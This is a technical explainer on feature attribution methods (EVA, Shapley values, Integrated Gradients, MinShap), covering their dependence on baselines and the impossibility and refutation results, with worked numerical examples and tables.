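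Suppose one class has the score x1x2 and another has a constant score of 0.5, so the model predicts the second class at (0, 0). If each feature can change by up to ε = 0.5, x1x2 can reach 0.25, and the overlap is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Holding x1 at 0 keeps x1x2 at 0 and lowers the overlap to −0.5. The same is true of x2, so each feature has an importance of 0.25. EVA therefore detects a joint effect that changing one feature at a time from (0, 0) would miss.

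The radius ε can change the ranking of the features. If the first class has the score 0.5x1 + x2² instead, the exact importances at (0, 0) are 0.5ε for x1 and ε² for x2. So x1 is five times as important as x2 when ε = 0.1, but half as important when ε = 1.

Fel and colleagues present EVA as the first explanation method guaranteed to cover its whole set of perturbations. That guarantee applies to the bounds, but EVA measures importance as the difference between two upper bounds, which may not be close to the true difference. Their comparison on handwritten digits suggests that looser bounds make the explanations less faithful. For the same network and region, the average overlap was 4.58 with the loosest verification method and 1.55 with the tightest. A benchmark score for how faithfully the explanations reflected the network rose from 0.222 to 0.428. The explanation therefore also depends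 on the choice of verification software.

The table compares running times with those of plain gradients and of Greedy-AS, a method that searches for small changes that alter the prediction.

| Images | Number of explanations | Gradients | EVA | Greedy-AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 500 | 0.04 s | 1.29 s | 335 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 0.16 s | 12.7 s | 4,618 s |
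| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 100 | 0.36 s | 6,454 s | 18,005 s |

The ImageNet figure comes from a hybrid version. Full verification didn't scale to that network, so Fel and colleagues estimated the ranges at an intermediate layer by sampling and verified only the layers after it. Because sampling can miss extreme values, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Does every single number need a choice?

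According to Sarpong and Commey, attributions depend on five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs and the rule for passing credit through a network. A broader claim would be that summarizing a feature's influence in a nonlinear function as a single number always requires choosing a region, comparison or weighting.

As the product model and x1² showed at the start, the effect of a step depends on the other features if there is an interaction, and on the starting value if the effect is curved. The change per unit is the same for every comparison only if f is linear in the feature, with the same slope everywhere. Otherwise, summarizing the effect in a single number requires choosing one comparison or combining several, for example by taking an average, which needs weights, or a maximum, which needs a region to search.

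Mase and colleagues give a measles example in which the function stays the same but the more important feature depends on the population. Suppose nobody catches measles without exposure, and exposure infects 90% of people without immunity and 3% of those with it. Exposure is the more important feature in a population that is mostly unexposed and not immune, while immunity is more important in one that is mostly exposed and immune.

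Two measures can rank features differently even when they cover the same region and the function has no interactions. Mase and colleagues list both the range of the output and the steepest slope among the possible measures for additive functions. For f = x1 + 0.1 · sin(20πx2), the earlier example of a straight line with a small, fast ripple, the range ranks x1 first and the steepest slope ranks x2 first.

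The derivative needs only f, x and the feature's units, so a user doesn't always have to supply a baseline or a training distribution. It still involves a comparison, because its definition compares f at x with f at inputs arbitrarily close to x. For a function of yes/no features, another option is to compute the share of inputs at which flipping x1 changes the output. For x1 AND x2, this share is 1/2. This method also needs no baseline or training distribution, but it gives every combination of feature values equal weight, including combinations that never occur.

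Yes-or-no questions, such as whether f depends on a feature anywhere in its domain or whether a feature is relevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense, require no choice of weighting. Measuring the size of a feature's influence does. For AND, scoring x1 by the fraction of abductive explanations that contain it gives 1 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (0, 0). Dividing one unit of credit equally among the features in each explanation, then averaging x1's credit over the explanations, gives 0.5 at both inputs.

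Recent proposals mostly change who chooses the baseline or distribution. *Back to the Baseline* generates a baseline from the model itself, using techniques for visualising what a network responds to. The result depends on how removing information is balanced against staying close to realistic images, and someone has to decide what balance is good. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) instead makes support from the data's distribution part of the definition of feature attribution. Contextual importance and EVA would presumably not qualify, since neither refers to how common an input is.

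Benchmarks also depend on a choice of baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods on models simple enough to have a known correct answer, but it defines that answer relative to a baseline, which is zero unless stated otherwise. A method that uses another baseline can therefore fail the test even if its attributions are exactly correct for that baseline. For example, a method that uses the mean as its baseline would fail on the linear function in the previous section.

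## What an attribution allows a user to conclude

People often act on attributions. A doctor may see no reason to stop a drug whose attribution is zero, and a loan applicant may try to increase a feature whose attribution is positive. Such decisions can be wrong even when the baseline is sensible, the calculation is exact and the method satisfies all its axioms.

Suppose a model scores a patient's recovery as f = x1(1 − 2x2), where x1 is 1 if the patient takes a drug and x2 is 1 if they are allergic to it. The drug raises the output by 1 for patients without the allergy and lowers it by 1 for patients with it. An allergic patient who takes the drug has the input (1, 1) and the output −1. The table shows how Baseline Shapley divides this output between the two features, using a baseline of (0, 0).

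| Order of change | Credit to the drug, x1 | Credit to the allergy, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug first | 1 | −2 |
| Allergy first | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −1 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same result, because the derivative with respect to x1 falls steadily from 1 to −1 along the line and averages zero. But stopping the drug would raise this patient's output from −1 to 0. The allergy's score is also a poor guide to the effect of changing the allergy alone, since removing it would raise the output by 2, from −1 to 1.

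A positive attribution doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output. If the output is f(x) = x(3 − x) for a dose x, a dose of 2 gets an attribution of 2 relative to a baseline of 0, but the slope at 2 is −1, so a slightly higher dose would lower the output. A large attribution doesn't show that the output is sensitive to small changes in the feature either. In the saturation example, x got the full credit of 1 where such changes had no effect.

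### Irrelevance implies zero, but zero doesn't imply irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the kind of irrelevance that a method targets from the kind that it identifies. Integrated Gradients targets independence of f from a feature along the path, and it gives a score of zero to any feature that has no effect there. To identify this kind of irrelevance, it would also have to give a nonzero score to every feature that does have an effect there. The drug example shows that it doesn't, because effects can cancel along the path. Partial dependence and ALE have the same limitation, because effects can cancel in their averages.

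Raskutti and colleagues list partial dependence as identifying its target exactly only because they define that target as a flat average curve. Their listing is correct, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether f uses the feature.

Different fairness criteria require a protected attribute to be irrelevant in different ways. Demographic parity, for example, requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. A marginal attribution of zero for ethnicity is not evidence of demographic parity, because the model may still use a proxy such as postcode.

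Contributions can cancel only if some are positive and others negative. If v(S) is the variance in the outcome that the features in S explain, adding a feature never lowers it, so a Shapley value of zero means that the feature adds nothing to any coalition. But as with Shapley effects, a feature can get credit even if it adds nothing once the others are known. Raskutti and colleagues illustrate this with a causal chain. For example, suppose rainfall determines river level, river level determines flood depth, and flood depth determines damage. Rainfall has variance 1, and each step adds independent noise with variance 1.

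| Feature | Variance explained alone | Added when the other two are known | Shapley value | Smallest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| River level | 2 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Flood depth | 3 | 1 | 1.83 | 1 |

Rainfall doesn't help predict damage once flood depth is known, but its Shapley value is positive because it helps in coalitions without the other two features.

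### MinShap: the smallest contribution instead of the average

*MinShap* (2026) proposes scoring each feature by its smallest contribution, as in the last column of the table. The method tests whether a feature still helps predict the outcome once all the others are known. It draws K random orders of the features, estimates each feature's contribution in every order, and counts a feature as significant if its smallest estimate exceeds a threshold.

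The test works best when few features matter. In the worst case, an unneeded feature carries some information about every feature that matters, so its contribution is zero only in orders where it comes after all of them. If two features matter, a random order places it after both with probability 1/3, and ten random orders include at least one such order 98% of the time. If 20 features matter, ten orders include one that places it after all 20 only 39% of the time. Drawing more orders raises these chances, but it also makes noise more likely to push a useful feature's smallest estimate below the threshold, so the test has more power with fewer orders.

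A feature whose minimum contribution over all coalitions is positive adds something when all the others are known, because the coalition of all the others is among those compared. A minimum of zero shows that the feature adds nothing to that coalition only under null monotonicity, the condition that a feature adding nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Interactions can violate this condition. For example, if the outcome is the product x1x2 and both features range independently from −1 to 1, neither feature explains any variance alone, so both have a minimum of zero even though together they determine the outcome.

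Raskutti and colleagues found this failure in simulations with 18 features, six of which they had built into a known structure. MinShap gave zero to every feature when the outcome depended on products of pairs of features, and also when each useful feature had a near copy. In the second case, the true contributions were small, and taking the minimum of noisy estimates biased the result downwards. On causal chains, MinShap correctly gave no importance to the intermediate features, while a Shapley method based on prediction error gave them some.

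### The impossibility theorems

A user often wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved a little and the others stayed the same. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat this as a statistical test in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The user has two hypotheses about the model f near the explained input, for example that it rises with feature j and that it falls, and must choose between them using only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each in the worst case over all models that fit the true hypothesis.

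The main theorem has three assumptions.

- The attribution method satisfies efficiency and a weak form of linearity. If f is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution must equal what its own function would get alone.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models with either hypothesized behaviour near the input and any simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.
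- At least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Under these assumptions, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin gives a sum of exactly 1, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

The proof constructs models that differ in the way the user wants to test but have the same attribution. The table shows such models for a single feature with x = 1 and a baseline of 0.

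| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(x, 3 − 5x) | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

With one feature, efficiency requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 1 concludes that the slope at 1 is negative with probability τ and positive otherwise. They are right with probability 1 − τ if the model is x and with probability τ if it is min(3x, 2 − x), and these probabilities add up to 1. The same construction works for any pair of local behaviours, because we can change a model outside the neighbourhood to make the two attributions match. Adding features that neither model uses doesn't help, since their attributions are zero in both cases. The last row shows the reverse problem. The models x and max(x, 3 − 5x) are identical from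 0.5 upwards, but their attributions at 1 are 1 and −2.

The theorem covers Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley and Shapley values based on the marginal expectation. It doesn't directly cover conditional Shapley values when features are dependent, because these can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, which violates the linearity condition. But when features are independent, conditional Shapley values equal the marginal ones, so the theorem applies to them too.

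The gradient does better on small changes. For any given smooth model, it shows whether the output is sensitive to the feature in a sufficiently small neighbourhood of the input. Bilodeau and colleagues use one neighbourhood size for a whole class of differentiable models, which also requires a limit on how quickly the slope can change, since a model can be flat at the input and steep right next to it.

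The random-guessing bound is a worst case, and attributions may be more informative for the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case, the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is a standard normal random number. They claim that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of these models if the average of xⁿ over the baseline distribution is between ½ and 1. This condition is not sufficient. For n = 2, the signs differ in 31% of models if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, but in only about 2% if it is always 0.8. The claim holds if the baseline also has mean zero.

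### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. The first is recourse, in which a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, such as a credit score, to get a better result. Bilodeau and colleagues define the correct answer by comparing the average output over slightly higher values of the feature with the average over slightly lower ones. In the second, an analyst wants to know whether the output depends on a feature that should not affect it, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For both tasks, sensitivity and specificity again add up to at most 1.

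They cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative risk of death. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the Shapley values alone, though it may still be correct. The researchers could have checked it by removing the criteria and recalculating the ratio.

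Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They trained ten networks on each and compared the attributions for 20 inputs with how the networks responded when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

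The recourse experiment treats a high attribution as a reason to raise the feature, as some published applications do, so its results partly reflect a misreading of attributions. In a linear model the attribution is β(x − b), so a feature with a positive slope gets a negative attribution whenever its value is below the baseline. This may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since a value can't be below the minimum. A careful user could divide the attribution by x − b to recover the slope. The theorem covers any such rule, so its worst-case bound still applies.

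### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model at the inputs it concerns. Suppose an analyst wants to know which of two cases holds: raising a feature by up to 0.05 changes the output by 0.01 or more at some point, or it never changes the output at all. The analyst also knows that the slope never exceeds 1 in size. They can evaluate the model at the current value and at five higher values spaced 0.01 apart. If the output changes by 0.01 anywhere in this range, it changes by at least 0.005 at the nearest of the five points, so six evaluations distinguish the two cases with certainty.

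For comparison, the SHAP settings in their tabular experiments combined 500 coalitions with 100 reference records, which makes 50,000 combinations for each explained input.

When several features can change together, the number of direct queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, such as ten watermark pixels, and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries detect a change with a probability of over 90% and never give a false alarm. The guarantee also depends on the limit on the slope, because without it the output could change in a narrow range between the queried points.

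### When an irrelevant feature ranks first

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare attributions with abductive explanations, the minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. They prove that a feature can have the largest Shapley value even if it is irrelevant, meaning that no such set contains it.

Their example with four yes/no features behaves like an alarm with a main switch, x4, and three sensors, x1 to x3. The alarm sounds (output 1) if the switch is on and exactly one sensor has failed. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the switch is on, all the sensors work, and the alarm is silent. When all three sensors work, the alarm stays silent whether the switch is on or off. If any sensor's state is unknown, the alarm might sound, so {x1, x2, x3} is the only abductive explanation and the switch is irrelevant.

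To calculate the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva average the output over all combinations of the unknown features, treating each combination as equally likely.

| Sensors known to work | Average output, switch unknown | Average output, switch known to be on | Contribution of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

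The Shapley value gives the four coalition sizes equal weight, so the switch gets 11/64, or about 0.17. All four attributions must add up to the output minus the average output, which is 0 − 3/16 = −3/16. This leaves a total of −23/64 for the three sensors, or about −0.12 each. The irrelevant switch therefore ranks first by absolute value.

Adding sensors increases the difference. With ten sensors and the same rule, the switch gets about 0.090 and each sensor about −0.0095. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up.

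In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features at all 16 inputs. The middle column of the table gives the percentage of functions with the problem at one or more inputs. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the percentage of all predictions with the problem.

| Problem | Functions | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
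| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero attribution | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| The same, and both attributions have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature has an attribution of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The most striking problem is rare among these predictions, but an irrelevant feature often outranks a relevant one. Neither column measures how common these problems are in practice, because trained models are not a random sample of all possible functions.

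### Guarantees and average contributions

A defender of Shapley values can reply that an average contribution differs from a guarantee. Turning the switch on doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, so its attribution is positive even though the alarm is silent with the switch on. Marques-Silva and Huang reject a defence based on the sign because the switch is needed neither to keep the prediction nor to change it. They are right that the switch isn't needed, but a positive average contribution doesn't imply that it is. A defence based only on the sign is still incomplete, because an irrelevant feature sometimes outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

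In their first paper on the subject, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that once a coalition of features guarantees the prediction, adding another feature doesn't change the average output. This explains the disagreement, because all nonzero contributions come from coalitions that don't guarantee the prediction, while relevance depends on which coalitions do.

Their examples are good evidence against using a Shapley ranking to find the facts that determine a prediction. An engineer who used the ranking to find out why the alarm was silent would start with the switch instead of the sensors. But the examples don't support the broader claim that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explaining models, because other users want average contributions. The papers also had mixed results in peer review. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference rejected *A Refutation* in 2023, according to the paper,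 but *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

Some relevant features get zero because their positive and negative contributions cancel. Consider the earlier function that returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. At (1, 1, 1), x1 adds ¼ when only x2 is known, subtracts ¼ when only x3 is known and otherwise adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, even though it belongs to an abductive explanation.

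One remedy is to keep the Shapley formula but redefine v(S) as 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature can't undo a guarantee, so contributions are never negative and can't cancel. A feature's value is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. For the alarm, each sensor gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. For the other function, x1 gets 1/6, x2 gets 2/3 and x3 gets 1/6. These scores no longer show whether a feature raises or lowers the average output.

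Any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features is also likely to be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point to a class of logical circuits for which ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing such a score would show whether a feature is relevant, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists on these circuits unless P = NP.

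A different baseline can also remove the problem. An engineer could compare the silent alarm with the three states in which it sounds, each with the switch on and one sensor failed. Averaging the Baseline Shapley values over these baselines gives −1/3 for each sensor and 0 for the switch. The attribution then addresses why the alarm is silent instead of sounding, which is closer to what the engineer wants to know.

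### Matching the method to the question

Different questions about the drug model f = x1(1 − 2x2) have different answers. Now x1 is the dose and x2 is the severity of the allergy, and the two are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The patient is again at (1, 1).

| Question | Measure | Dose, x1 | Allergy, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does this patient's output change with the feature? | Derivative | −1 | −2 |
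| How does the average output change as the feature goes from 0 to 1? | Partial dependence | 0 | −1 |
| What share of the output's variance involves the feature? | Total Sobol' index | 25% | 100% |
| What is the feature's share in the difference from (0, 0)? | Baseline Shapley or Integrated Gradients | 0 | −1 |
| Which features guarantee that the output is not positive? | Abductive explanation | Not needed | Sufficient alone |

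A hospital can conclude from the flat partial dependence curve that higher doses do not go with better predicted recovery on average. But the curve would mislead someone choosing a dose for one patient. The total Sobol' index shows that the dose matters, but not which patients the drug helps.

The baseline attribution compares this patient with someone who has no allergy and takes no drug. It assigns the whole difference to the allergy. That is one reasonable way to divide the difference, but it doesn't give the doctor a basis for choosing a treatment. The derivative shows that a slightly lower dose would raise this patient's output. To find the effect of stopping the drug completely, the doctor can evaluate f at (0, 1), where the output is 0 instead of −1.
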